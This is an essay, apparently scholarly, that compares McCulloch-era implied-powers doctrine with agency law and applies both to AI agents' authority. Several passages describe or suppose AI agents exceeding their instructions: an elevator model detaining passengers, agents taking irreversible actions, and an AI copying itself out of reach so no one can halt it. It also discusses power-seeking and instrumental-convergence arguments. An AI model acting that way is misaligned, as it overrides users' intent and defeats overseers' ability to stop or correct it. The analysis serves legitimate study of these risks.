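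Story's worry about instability was justified because Congress had created, dropped and revived a national bank within twenty-five years. But a President who vetoes a bill on constitutional grounds only keeps Congress from using a power on that occasion, and Congress can override him with a two-thirds vote in each house. Jackson's veto worked because the bank's charter was due to expire. If Congress had made the bank permanent in 1816, he would have had no renewal to veto.

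### Paper money in 1870 and 1871

The Court used Marshall's test against Congress after the Civil War. In June 1860 a Mrs. Hepburn had promised to pay Henry Griswold $11,250 on 20 February 1862, and at the time such a debt had to be paid in gold or silver coin. Five days after the debt fell due, Congress authorized $150 million in paper notes to help pay for the war. Creditors had to accept the notes as legal tender at face value, but the government did not have to exchange them for coin on demand.

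Griswold sued, and in March 1864 Hepburn offered him $12,720 in the new notes. By July a gold dollar cost $2.85 in paper. At that rate, a creditor owed $1,000 in coin had to accept notes worth about $351 in gold.

Chief Justice Salmon Chase had overseen the issue of these notes as Treasury Secretary. In *Hepburn v. Griswold* (1870), he accepted that Congress could issue them but held that it could not make them legal tender for debts contracted before the act. He quoted the McCulloch test, called it settled, and found that the law failed it in three ways.

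Chase first denied that the measure was an appropriate and plainly adapted means of carrying on the war. Supporters had argued that legal tender made the notes easier to spend, and that the government needed to spend money to fight. Chase answered that every federal power involves spending money, so the same reasoning would let Congress make notes legal tender under its power to establish post offices. As evidence, he noted that Congress had authorized $300 million in notes of the new national banks without making them legal tender, and they circulated on equal terms with the legal tender notes. In his view, people accepted government notes mainly because they could pay taxes with them. He saw little benefit to the government in making people who had lent money years earlier accept the notes as repayment.

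This argument was about whether the means worked, which a court may consider under Marshall's test. Chase also wrote that even if legal tender helped the notes circulate, it could not be an appropriate means if the harm it did to the currency was much greater. That is close to judging whether a law is wise, which Marshall had left to Congress.

Chase's other two grounds concerned the law's effect on creditors. He said it was contrary to the Constitution's spirit because it impaired contracts, which the Constitution expressly forbids only the states to do. He also said it took property without due process, which the Fifth Amendment forbids Congress to do. He compared it to a law that made a buyer accept fifty or seventy-five acres in satisfaction of a contract for a hundred.

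Justice Samuel Miller, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the measure had saved the government. The war was costing more than a million dollars a day, soldiers had gone unpaid, and the banks had stopped redeeming their own notes in coin. Miller believed the government's notes would soon have become worthless if they paid no interest and nobody had to accept them. Once the notes could be used to pay debts, everyone who owed money had a use for them. Earlier debts therefore created an immediate demand for the notes, which answers Chase's point about those debts. Judges were poorly placed to decide whether that demand was large enough to matter, because the question was about money and credit.

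Chase's best reply was that if Congress had the final word on which means were related to its powers, a government of limited powers would become one of unlimited powers.

His victory lasted about fifteen months. President Ulysses Grant appointed two new justices, and in 1871 the Court reversed itself by five votes to four in *Knox v. Lee*. The Court first reasoned that denying Congress the power in any emergency would leave the government without a possible means of "self-preservation." *Not So Sweeping After All* (Engdahl 2011) quotes the passage that matters most for Marshall's test, in which the Court said that a law's degree of necessity, or its relative appropriateness, "if it has any appropriateness," was for Congress to consider.

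Taken literally, the last phrase removes the limit. Marshall had refused to ask how much a law helped, but only where it was "really calculated" to help. Engdahl does not take the phrase literally, and argues that Congress can be wrong about how well a means will work, but that the law must still have a sufficient link to a listed end.

### The child labor tax

The most prominent case on pretext came in 1922. Congress had banned goods made with child labor from interstate commerce, and the Court had struck down the ban in 1918. Congress responded with a tax of 10 percent of a year's net profits on factories that knowingly employed children under fourteen or made slightly older children work long hours. The Drexel Furniture Company of North Carolina paid $6,312.79 because it had employed one boy under fourteen, and then sued for a refund.

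In *Bailey v. Drexel Furniture Co.*, Chief Justice William Howard Taft held for eight justices that the federal charge on companies employing children was a penalty, not a tax. A company owed the same share of its profits whether it employed one child for a day or five hundred for a year. It owed nothing if it had honestly mistaken a child's age, which would be strange in a law meant to raise revenue. Labor officials as well as tax officials could inspect the factory. Taft quoted Marshall's warning about pretext and concluded that Congress was using its taxing power to regulate labor, a subject the Court then reserved to the states.

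Taft inferred the law's purpose from how it worked, without guessing what individual members of Congress wanted, so pretext became something a court could test. But the doctrine soon lost most of its importance. From 1937 the Court refused to look for hidden motives behind a tax that raised some revenue. In 1941, *United States v. Darby* overruled the 1918 decision and allowed Congress to keep goods out of interstate commerce because of the conditions in which people made them, so Congress no longer needed to disguise a child labor law as a tax.

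Under the modern rule, as Engdahl states it, a law that serves a listed end remains valid even if Congress also wanted something outside the list, and Congress may prefer one means because it serves both. For example, officials can require records of drug sales to collect a tax on them, even if Congress mainly wanted to help the police. This is sensible, since most laws have several purposes. But it means a separate rule against pretext has little effect, because a law already stands or falls on whether it has a real link to a listed end, whatever its other purposes. Madison had made this complaint with his example of the tobacco monopoly.

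### Six marijuana plants

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), nobody doubted that Congress had a genuine purpose. It had banned marijuana nationwide under its power to regulate interstate commerce, while California allowed patients to use it on a doctor's recommendation. Federal agents destroyed six plants that Diane Monson grew at home. Angel Raich received her marijuana free from two people who grew it for her. Neither woman bought or sold any, and none of it left the state.

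The Court ruled for the government, six to three. Justice John Paul Stevens, relying on *Wickard*, wrote that Congress needed only a rational basis for believing that home-grown marijuana, taken together, would affect the national market. He reasoned that some of it might leak into illegal trade, and that officials could not easily tell it from marijuana grown elsewhere.

Under that standard, it is enough that a reasonable legislator could have thought the means would work, and the government does not have to prove that it does. Marshall's phrase "really calculated" could support a stricter inquiry into how much medical marijuana was likely to reach the illegal market, but Stevens did not require proof of that.

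Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but based it on the Necessary and Proper Clause. In his view, Congress could regulate local activity that was not commerce when doing so was necessary to make a wider regulation of commerce effective. He treated the national ban as the end and control over home growing as a means to it.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that this would reward Congress for legislating broadly. A narrow law against selling marijuana across state lines might not need to reach Monson's plants, but a ban on all marijuana would be easier to evade if it exempted them. The objection is serious because an agent who can choose the size of its task can also increase the powers that the task implies. Congress must still start with something it may lawfully regulate, but the interstate market, which qualifies, is very large.

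### Detention after a sentence

*United States v. Comstock* (2010) involved a longer series of implications. A 2006 law let the federal government keep prisoners in custody after their sentences ended if a court found them mentally ill and sexually dangerous. Six days before Graydon Comstock's 37-month sentence was due to end, the government certified him as such a person. The Constitution lists no power to confine dangerous people.

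The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two. Justice Stephen Breyer gave five considerations in its favor:

1. The Necessary and Proper Clause gives Congress broad authority to choose means that are rationally related to a listed power.
2. Congress had long provided for the care and confinement of mentally ill federal prisoners.
3. The government was already responsible for these prisoners and had good reason to protect the public from them.
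4. The law respected the states' interests, because officials first had to ask whether a state would take custody.
5. The law was narrow, and its link to listed powers was not too remote. At that point the government had applied it to 105 people, out of more than 188,000 federal prisoners.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the law carried out no listed power. Congress may punish crimes that interfere with interstate commerce and run prisons to hold the people it punishes. But someone who has completed a sentence has already been punished, so holding that person longer may do nothing to enforce the original law. Breyer answered that the listed power behind the criminal law also justified the prison and the government's responsibility for the people it had put there. He refused to limit Congress to laws one step removed from a listed power. Marshall had approved a similar series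 of steps in his example of the mail robbers.

Thomas was right that the link weakens at the last step, and Breyer's better argument is about responsibility. Siegel points out that a long federal sentence can cut a prisoner's ties to his home state, and that each state may hope another will pay to confine him. Congress was therefore dealing with a problem that the federal government had helped create and the states were handling badly. Lawson thinks none of this matters, because holding someone beyond a sentence is a great power that Congress cannot have by implication.

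Breyer's list suggests several ways a future law could fail. But he did not say whether a law that lacked any one of the five would fail, or how a court should weigh one against another. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result, thought the government should have to show a connection that existed in fact, not just one that someone could imagine.

### A record of no defeats

Calabresi and colleagues report that the Supreme Court has never held a federal law unconstitutional because it was not "necessary" to carry out a federal power. Lawson and Siegel word this more carefully, saying the Court has never done so on that "stated ground."

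The extra word matters because of *Hepburn*. Chase treated "necessary and proper" as equivalent to the conditions in the McCulloch test, so when he held that legal tender was not a plainly adapted means, he in substance found it not constitutionally necessary. He did not put it that way, though, and he called his argument from the Constitution's spirit and prohibitions the decisive one. Lawson and Siegel's finding holds as they worded it, but it would be misleading to infer from it that the Court has never rejected a means for being too weakly connected to its end.

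In the same term, the Court also refused, in *United States v. Dewitt*, to apply a federal ban on certain flammable lamp oils to sales within a state. The government argued that the ban would increase sales of other oils, which Congress taxed. The Court thought this effect too remote and uncertain to justify the ban.

The record also depends on which clause the judges name. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. The government had argued that guns lead to violent crime, that crime raises insurance costs and harms education, and that poorly educated citizens weaken the economy. The Court saw that this reasoning would let Congress regulate almost anything, which was Madison's objection to the bank. It treated the case as one about the commerce power. Engdahl argues that when Congress regulates something because it affects commerce,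 it is relying on the Necessary and Proper Clause. If he is right, *Lopez* is another case in which the means was too remote, although the Court named the Commerce Clause.

These cases show that Congress has sometimes lost, but not that the limit is strong. The Court soon overruled *Hepburn*, and ten years after *Lopez* it upheld the application of federal drug law to Monson's plants. The small number of defeats does not prove that the test sets no limit, either. Courts would also strike down few laws under a good test if Congress mostly passed laws that met it, and most of the leading laws met even Calabresi and Lawson's stricter standard.

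### Whether the limit disappeared or moved

Roane would probably say his prediction came true. Congress regulates farming, factories, schools and medicine, often under powers whose text mentions none of them, and judges usually ask only whether Congress's reasons are rational. On this view, the Constitution's list of powers still exists but now keeps Congress out of few subjects.

A defender of *McCulloch* could answer that the limits on Congress now come from express prohibitions, such as the one against abridging free speech. Courts often strike down federal laws for violating these prohibitions, and Marshall's test always depended on them. But they protect only what someone thought to write down, so they do not replace a limited list of powers, which is supposed to exclude a subject even if no one has mentioned it.

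The word "proper" provides another limit. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court held that Congress could not make state officials help carry out a federal gun law, however useful their help might be. Lawson and Siegel explain that the law was not proper because it ignored the boundary between federal and state government. Engdahl connects this rule to Marshall's requirement that a measure be consistent with the Constitution's spirit. The Court later applied the word more broadly in the insurance mandate ruling. But *Printz* does not bar Congress from regulating a subject, so Congress could still regulate gun sales and use federal officials to do it.

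Courts could also require Congress to show its reasoning. Engdahl quotes Justice Robert Jackson's view, from a 1953 case about gambling machines, that Congress must have "explicitly and deliberately resolved" how the means serves the end. Judges can check for that without deciding how necessary the law is. But Congress can learn to write a suitable explanation for almost anything. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), Congress had collected extensive evidence that violence against women harmed the economy, but the Court still struck down a federal right to sue attackers because the majority thought this reasoning would justify too much.

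Politics has sometimes limited federal power more effectively than the courts. Congress let the first bank expire in 1811, and Jackson vetoed the renewal of the second after the Court had upheld it. Newmyer notes that in Marshall's time the states were closely involved in federal politics, since their legislatures elected the senators and could expect loyalty in return. The Seventeenth Amendment gave that choice to the voters in 1913. Voters may care about limits on federal power, but they may also want a particular law's benefits, and a state legislature has a more direct interest in keeping its own authority.

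## What an AI agent may now do without being told

Private agents in the United States now work under a rule that sounds almost as generous as Marshall's. It appears in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2006. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal has asked for or implied, and also any act "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives." Lawyers call the unstated part implied authority. Legal scholars have begun to ask how far the rule suits AI agents, which plan and act toward a goal with little supervision.

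Randolph told Washington that to be necessary was to be incidental. Section 2.02 joins the two words with "or," so an act can be within an agent's authority without being necessary. The modern rule therefore does not use Jefferson's test of strict necessity.

### Reasonable understanding

The agent's authority is limited to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's instructions and objectives, as the agent "reasonably understands" them when deciding what to do. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), an online law text, uses the example of someone who agrees to repair a car's brakes. The owner doesn't have to authorize the use of a half-inch socket or say which way to turn it. The repairer can presumably order the parts too, but can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology, even though it might well produce better brakes.

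If the agent knows what the principal means by an instruction, that meaning controls. Otherwise, the instruction means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean, given the context, the facts the agent has notice of, and the agent's duty of loyalty to the principal. Under Section 2.01, reprinted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority only if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way.

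Marshall compared the bank with Congress's fiscal powers and left voters to decide whether a lawful bank was a good idea. A private agent also has to consider what its principal would want, so a means can serve the end well and still be unauthorized because the principal would obviously object to it.

Agency law also allows an agent's authority to change with circumstances, an idea Hamilton thought absurd. The agent's understanding has to be reasonable when the agent acts. A buyer with authority to pay the usual price for wheat on Monday may need to call the owner on Tuesday if the price has tripled.

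The casebook's other examples, adapted from the Restatement, show how narrow an agent's implied authority can be. Paul hires Adam to buy several first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement, since nobody can buy the books without one. But if the seller is Paul's enemy from junior high school and adds a clause sending all of Paul's bullying claims to arbitration, Adam has no authority to sign. A reasonable person would not think that an order for books covered giving up a trial over something unrelated. The casebook traces a variant of this example to a 2018 case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina, Inc.* The court held that a lawyer hired to help with taxes and an estate had no authority to sign hospital admission papers that contained an arbitration clause.

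An AI agent that shops online meets the same problem in most purchases, because the buyer has to accept the seller's terms. Accepting ordinary terms is incidental to buying the books, but accepting an unusual clause may not be. An agent that treats clicking "I agree" as a routine step will not notice the difference.

The rule also covers the resources an agent acquires. Someone who agrees to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. Buying a filling station would make running out of fuel less likely, but the driver could not reasonably think the principal wanted that. So authority to acquire resources extends about as far as the task normally requires, and an agent cannot expand it by arguing that more resources would make success more likely.

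### A million dollars from a retail platform

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules to a much vaguer instruction. A user gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur, proposed this task in 2023 as a test of what AI could do. The user does not specify the platform, the goods, the customers or the permitted kinds of marketing.

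Kolt says the agent has to exercise discretion, as a human agent would. He finds in the Restatement duties to interpret the principal's words and situation, to infer reasonably what the principal wants and, in some circumstances, to ask. He therefore describes authority as something that principal and agent keep working out after the first instruction.

On this approach, a reasonable agent would probably take the $100,000 as the most the user is willing to risk. Borrowing another $200,000 in the user's name might improve the odds of reaching $1 million, but it would expose the user to a loss that nothing in the instruction suggests they accepted. The nineteenth-century mine manager who could not borrow on the owners' credit, even in an emergency, was in a similar position.

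Other limits are harder to infer. Kolt points out that profit is easy to measure and ethically dubious business practices are not, so a system trained to pursue profit may sacrifice ethics. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that if designers forget to mention something, AI systems will often push it to an extreme value. A rule against illegal conduct helps, but it would still allow legal sales tactics that embarrass the user.

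Kolt suggests two remedies. Developers could impose a duty of loyalty, so that an AI agent resolves doubts about its instructions in the user's interest. They could also build agents that are uncertain about what their principals want, which would give the agents more reason to check. But he acknowledges that an agent can ask too often, since a principal who has to approve everything might as well do the work.

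Suppose, for illustration, that interrupting the user costs $5 of their time. If there is a 1 percent chance that they would object to a purchase, and a purchase they objected to would cost them $300, then going ahead without asking has an expected cost of $3, so the agent should not interrupt. For a $40,000 order with the same chance of an objection, the expected cost is $400, so the agent should ask. The weak point is the 1 percent estimate, because it comes from the agent whose judgment is in question. If the true chance of an objection to the $300 purchase is 20 percent, the expected cost is $60, and the agent should have asked. The calculation also only helps an agent decide when to ask, and does not authorize an act that the user would plainly refuse.

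### Overnight mail and expensive eggs

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare implied authority with the familiar problem in computer science that nobody can write down every constraint on a system that acts in the real world. In their example, a principal wants a document sent by overnight mail to arrive by 10 a.m. and sets a limit of $100, but does not choose a carrier. An agent who picks UPS at $95 over the Postal Service at $75 because of recent problems with the mail has probably acted within its authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded its authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

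The example works because the principal supplied a number. Riedl and Desai also discuss a real shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Its user presumably wanted the best price, but they note that the right choice is less obvious when bird flu has made eggs scarce. A person shopping for someone else would usually notice that $31 was a strange price for eggs and call. Under section 2.02, an agent should make the same inference, which takes no more knowledge of the egg market than most shoppers have.

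Developers try to instill such judgment through alignment training, which adjusts a model after its initial training so that it follows instructions and avoids harmful responses. Riedl and Desai thought in 2025 that this made an agent with a harmless goal increasingly unlikely to adopt an overtly harmful plan. They were responding to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who imagined a student asking for help with a boring class and an AI agent calling in a bomb threat. They were more worried about less obvious failures. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500, and the agent finds it at $425 and $450. If the company behind the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller, the agent may buy at $450, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. The purchase is within the user's limit, so only a duty of loyalty makes it wrong.

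In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) propose using agency law as a specification for software rather than applying it directly. The law would supply a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and engineers would decide how to meet them. They are confident in this approach largely because of APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests services from another. A store's server can reject an order above a certain amount no matter what the AI agent requests. They consider such controls arguably stronger than the law's ways of disciplining a human agent, who can break a rule and face the penalty later.

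That helps with limits that someone can state in advance, but less with implied authority, which concerns acts that nobody thought to permit or forbid. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone had validly granted that authority. Similarly, Barrett's babysitter had a credit card that the amusement park would accept, but the card did not prove that the parents had authorized the trip. Kolt makes the same point by citing the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that the purposes for which an agent may use a power are narrower than those for which the agent could use it.

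Blycha and colleagues want each AI agent registered to an identified person or company, with software that checks every act against a legal document in real time. Such a system could easily enforce a spending limit. If the document did not mention an act, someone would still have to decide whether it was incidental to the task, so the old question of implied powers would arise again when the software checked the act.

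### Whether software can be an agent

A more basic objection is that agency, under section 1.01 of the Restatement, exists only if the principal and the agent both consent, and software cannot consent in any sense the law recognizes. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, argues that AI systems also can't hold property or lose a license. Human agents stay loyal partly because they fear for their money and reputation, which a model doesn't have.

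The paper's other argument is that several parties control an AI agent, whereas a human agent normally answers to one principal. This would hold even if a legislature made AI systems legal persons. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer adds instructions, and the user makes requests. When a traveler tells Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight to Seattle for under $300, the AI is legally closer to being the airline's agent, and the traveler is the third party it deals with, though the traveler may think of it as their own agent. Making the model obey only the user would not help, because it would then carry out illegal and harmful orders too.

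The objection is right that liability cannot discipline the software itself, but courts have had little difficulty holding someone else responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening of job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. The agent in that case was the company, a legal person that can consent and pay damages.

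The objection is weaker when section 2.02 is used only as a standard of conduct. A developer can ask whether a reasonable person in the model's position would have thought the user wanted the $31 eggs, without assuming that the model owes anyone a duty. But the rule starts with any meaning that the agent knows the principal intended, which is hard to apply to AI because, as Kolt notes, finding out what an AI system "knows" is an open scientific problem. The reasonable person's reading is easier to use because it depends on the information the model had, which a developer can often check in a log.

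The point about several masters is harder to answer. Section 2.02 refers to "the principal's objectives," so anyone applying it to a model must first know whose objectives count and what happens when those objectives conflict. The companies that build the models have had to decide both questions themselves.

### The developers' own rules

OpenAI sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In agency terms, the user is a principal whose authority OpenAI and the developer have already limited.

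In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models must do more than interpret specific instructions. It wants them to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don’t explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. Much like section 2.02 of the Restatement, this grants implied authority, limited by the principal's wishes. A new subsection covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what people want, which corresponds to the Restatement's rule that an agent must consider circumstances it has notice of.

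The revised Spec also tells models to account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, as part of minimizing harm. OpenAI was more specific before the revision. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it described a model working as an agent as filling in missing details on its own "while carefully controlling real-world side effects." The October 2025 Spec (OpenAI, 2025) also recommended reducing the damage from a model's mistakes by staying within bounds, expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make informed decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the concern with side effects has probably survived the rewording.

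A rule that requires a model to control side effects is stricter than agency law's ordinary test of authority. An agent's authority depends on what the principal wants, and the principal may not care what happens to a stranger's website. Under a side-effects rule, the model must consider the stranger anyway.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the new Spec's examples. He writes that in many of them, several considerations support the same answer, so they do not teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. If he is right, this is an important weakness, because few people need help judging the socket wrench or the braking laboratory, and most disputes about implied authority concern acts somewhere between them.

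Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models and treats as the final authority on how they should behave. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude to read, and used words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to "draw on human concepts by default." This matters for implied authority because a standard based on what a reasonable person would infer is of little use to a system that can't make such inferences. The human writing used to train a model includes many examples of people interpreting each other's requests.

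Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution for its general-access models and acknowledges that some models built for specialized uses do not fully fit it. Anthropic also warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals.

### What the models have done

Some early failures had little to do with authority. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, an experiment cited by Desai and Riedl. Customers persuaded the model to sell goods at a loss. It turned down an offer with a 567 percent markup and began to hoard tungsten cubes for a refrigerator meant for snacks and drinks. A shopkeeper has authority to set prices and choose stock, so most of these were bad decisions within the model's authority, though stocking the cubes came close to exceeding it.

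Anthropic has since studied other incidents. Its alignment team's web page, *Alignment*, lists an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents and a report of 9 October 2026 with examples of unintended actions, some from evaluations and some from the company's internal use of Claude. The examples from internal use show that the problem is not confined to artificial tests.

Suppose the people running a security test tell a model to break into several computers and say that all of them are simulated. By mistake, one belongs to a real company, and the model finds customer records on it that look genuine. Until then, the model has good reason to think it is doing what the testers want. But under section 2.02, a reasonable reading of an instruction also takes into account the circumstances the agent has notice of, and a careful human tester who saw those records would stop and ask. The testers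 could not authorize the break-in anyway because, as Riedl and Desai put it, a principal's authority never supersedes the law.

The model in this example uses the kind of means its task calls for, and each step is obviously related to the assigned end. It overreaches because the target is a company that never agreed to take part, which turns an authorized exercise into an intrusion. A test that only compared means with ends would not detect this overreach.

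On 16 November 2026 California sued the OpenAI Foundation over several alleged cyberattacks involving OpenAI's agents and models, including a July incident that affected Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the complaint alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. Because they concern the company's own conduct, the state may not need to show that a model was anyone's legal agent or had exceeded its authority.

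Blycha and colleagues think companies will find it hard to defend themselves by saying a model's behavior was unpredictable. Negligence law generally requires a person to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Published incidents already show AI agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, so Blycha and colleagues argue that anyone who deploys an agent should know it may do the same.

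## Whether an AI's permitted ends would license any useful means

Marshall's reasoning suggests that a user may unknowingly authorize an AI agent to go beyond its explicit instructions by assigning it an end that almost anything could help to achieve. In that case, the user could not say that nobody authorized what the agent did.

Nobody seems to have published an argument that applies the law of implied powers to AI mandates, so there is no literature to correct mistakes in the comparison. The nearest comparisons concern interpretation. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) takes a remark about teaching models to apply broad principles instead of following rules mechanically and suggests that it also suits Supreme Court justices. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) cites *McCulloch*,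 but only on the supremacy of federal law. The Institute for Law & AI warns that calling a technical document a "constitution" invites direct comparison with the U.S. Constitution, and says people should work out precisely where the two are alike.

### From a list of ends to open-ended means

The worry can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI mandate grants the AI certain ends.
2. A grant of ends carries with it every means that is plainly adapted to them.
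3. Money, computing power and freedom from interruption are plainly adapted to almost any end.
4. Almost any AI mandate therefore licenses the AI to seek money, computing power and freedom from interruption.

He and colleagues describe a small case of this kind of reasoning. They told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a strict lockdown over a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of it wanted to go to the lobby. The model shut the doors and kept them inside. Asimov's laws don't mention a power to detain people, but detention was a means of preventing harm. The model released the couple after the researchers said some time had passed.

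The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise gives only part of Marshall's view. He also required a means to be appropriate, not prohibited, and consistent with the letter and spirit of the Constitution, and he thought some powers too great to be implied at all.

These conditions may protect a principal less well in an AI mandate than in the Constitution. The framers followed the list of Congress's powers with a list of things Congress may not do, and the Bill of Rights soon added more prohibitions. A manager who writes two paragraphs of instructions for an AI will probably forbid very little, so the condition that a means not be prohibited will rule out few means.

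A list of ends may not have limited even Congress. Schwartz (2021), in *McCulloch v. Maryland and the Incoherence of Enumerationism*, asks whether a list alone can meaningfully limit an effective national government with implied powers. If it cannot, a developer should not expect much protection from a list of permitted ends either.

### Why the same means serve so many ends

The third premise goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), in which Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives," meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so its goal gives it a reason to prevent that. More computing power would improve its play. A later page on his website, *rational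 agents have universal drives* (2013), adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. The robot would have reason to seek money and survival even if it valued neither for its own sake.

Omohundro also doubted that barriers would hold. He said that if designers gave a system a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the changed computations.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The paper lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Giving an agent a modest goal does not necessarily prevent this. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources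 to check that it had made 32, as long as checking had no downside for it and it had no better option.

Bostrom also described limits to the thesis. Acquiring resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do it or that have equally powerful rivals. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy.

More recent work gives the premise qualified support. *The Veto Variable* (2026) builds on Bostrom's thesis. It treats the possibility that a human will override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal is, and it counts keeping options open among the things that most goals favor. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the idea a more careful mathematical form. He says roughly that an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of possible results. For four definitions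 of "larger," he proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one.

But Tarsney also proves that no measure of power of this kind can rank every pair of options. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An "exclusion" option lets the agent rule out any one and leaves an equal chance of the other three. A "promotion" option lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with a 1/6 chance of each of the rest. If the agent finds three outcomes equally good and one bad, exclusion guarantees a good outcome, while promotion gives only a 5/6 chance of one. If the agent likes only one outcome, promotion gives it a 1/2 chance of getting it, and exclusion only 1/3. So nobody can say which option an agent is more likely to choose without knowing something about its goals.

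Tarsney thinks his results predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world where nobody can get that much power and trying is risky. He thinks near-absolute power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they already expected to do very well or would have to give up a great deal to get it.

The main recent criticism is Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even an agent that wants some power may not want enough to disempower humanity.

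Thorstad applies this to a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Their model includes an agent that can enter one of two rooms or shut down permanently. Each room leads to several further states, while shutdown leads only to itself. Most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favor entering a room, because a shuffle favors shutdown only if it puts a high reward on that single state. Thorstad replies that an agent acts on its actual values, not on shuffled versions of them. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents should prefer to count sheep forever. He argues that if this seems silly, counting states is a poor guide to behavior.

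These are good objections to a prediction, but the argument about AI mandates concerns what an AI is permitted to do. It needs only the weaker claim that money and freedom from interruption would help, and Thorstad accepts that such things can be useful for many goals. It also doesn't need randomly generated goals, since anyone can read the mandate and ask whether more money would help with the ends it names.

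Thorstad's bank example is also less reassuring if an AI believes it has permission. Thorstad holds back partly because he respects the law. An AI trained to stay within its authority would hold back for a similar reason, but only from acts it considered outside that authority. If it read its mandate as broadly as Marshall's test seems to allow, that restraint would no longer stop it from acquiring money.

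*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related objection to the prediction. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals without serving its goals as a whole, so one can't infer that the agent will pursue it. Hamilton's and Marshall's tests are more permissive, because they require a law to be connected to only one listed power. An AI that copied this approach could justify an expensive measure by its duty to prevent shortages, even if its mandate also required it to save money. A mandate should therefore require any means to be acceptable in light of all the mandate's ends together.

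### Keeping a hospital group supplied

Suppose that a group of hospitals gives an AI a mandate to keep them supplied with medicines and equipment. It can see the stock records, place orders and spend from a supply budget. The mandate contains no prohibitions, though ordinary law still applies. Over its first year, the AI considers five acts:

- It could reorder stock that is running low.
- It could hire a courier to move supplies between hospitals.
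- It could found a purchasing company that would combine the group's orders with those of other hospitals and bargain for lower prices.
- It could lobby the government to relax import rules that keep out a foreign version of a scarce drug.
- It could copy itself to computers outside the group's control, so that no one could halt deliveries.

The four tests would probably give these answers:

| Act | Strict necessity test | Close connection test | Obvious relation test | McCulloch test |
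|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering stock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hiring a courier | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founding a purchasing company | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| Lobbying on import rules | No | No | Probably | Doubtful |
| Copying itself elsewhere | No, while others can order supplies | No | Yes on the basic criterion, probably no once existing rights count | No, but only because of the spirit condition and the rule on great powers |

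Reordering is hardly an implied power, since the mandate would be worthless without it. Hiring a courier is slightly harder to justify on Jefferson's view, because a hospital van might do the same job. But he accepted that the Treasury could choose among several ordinary ways of paying its creditors, and a courier is an ordinary way to spend a supply budget.

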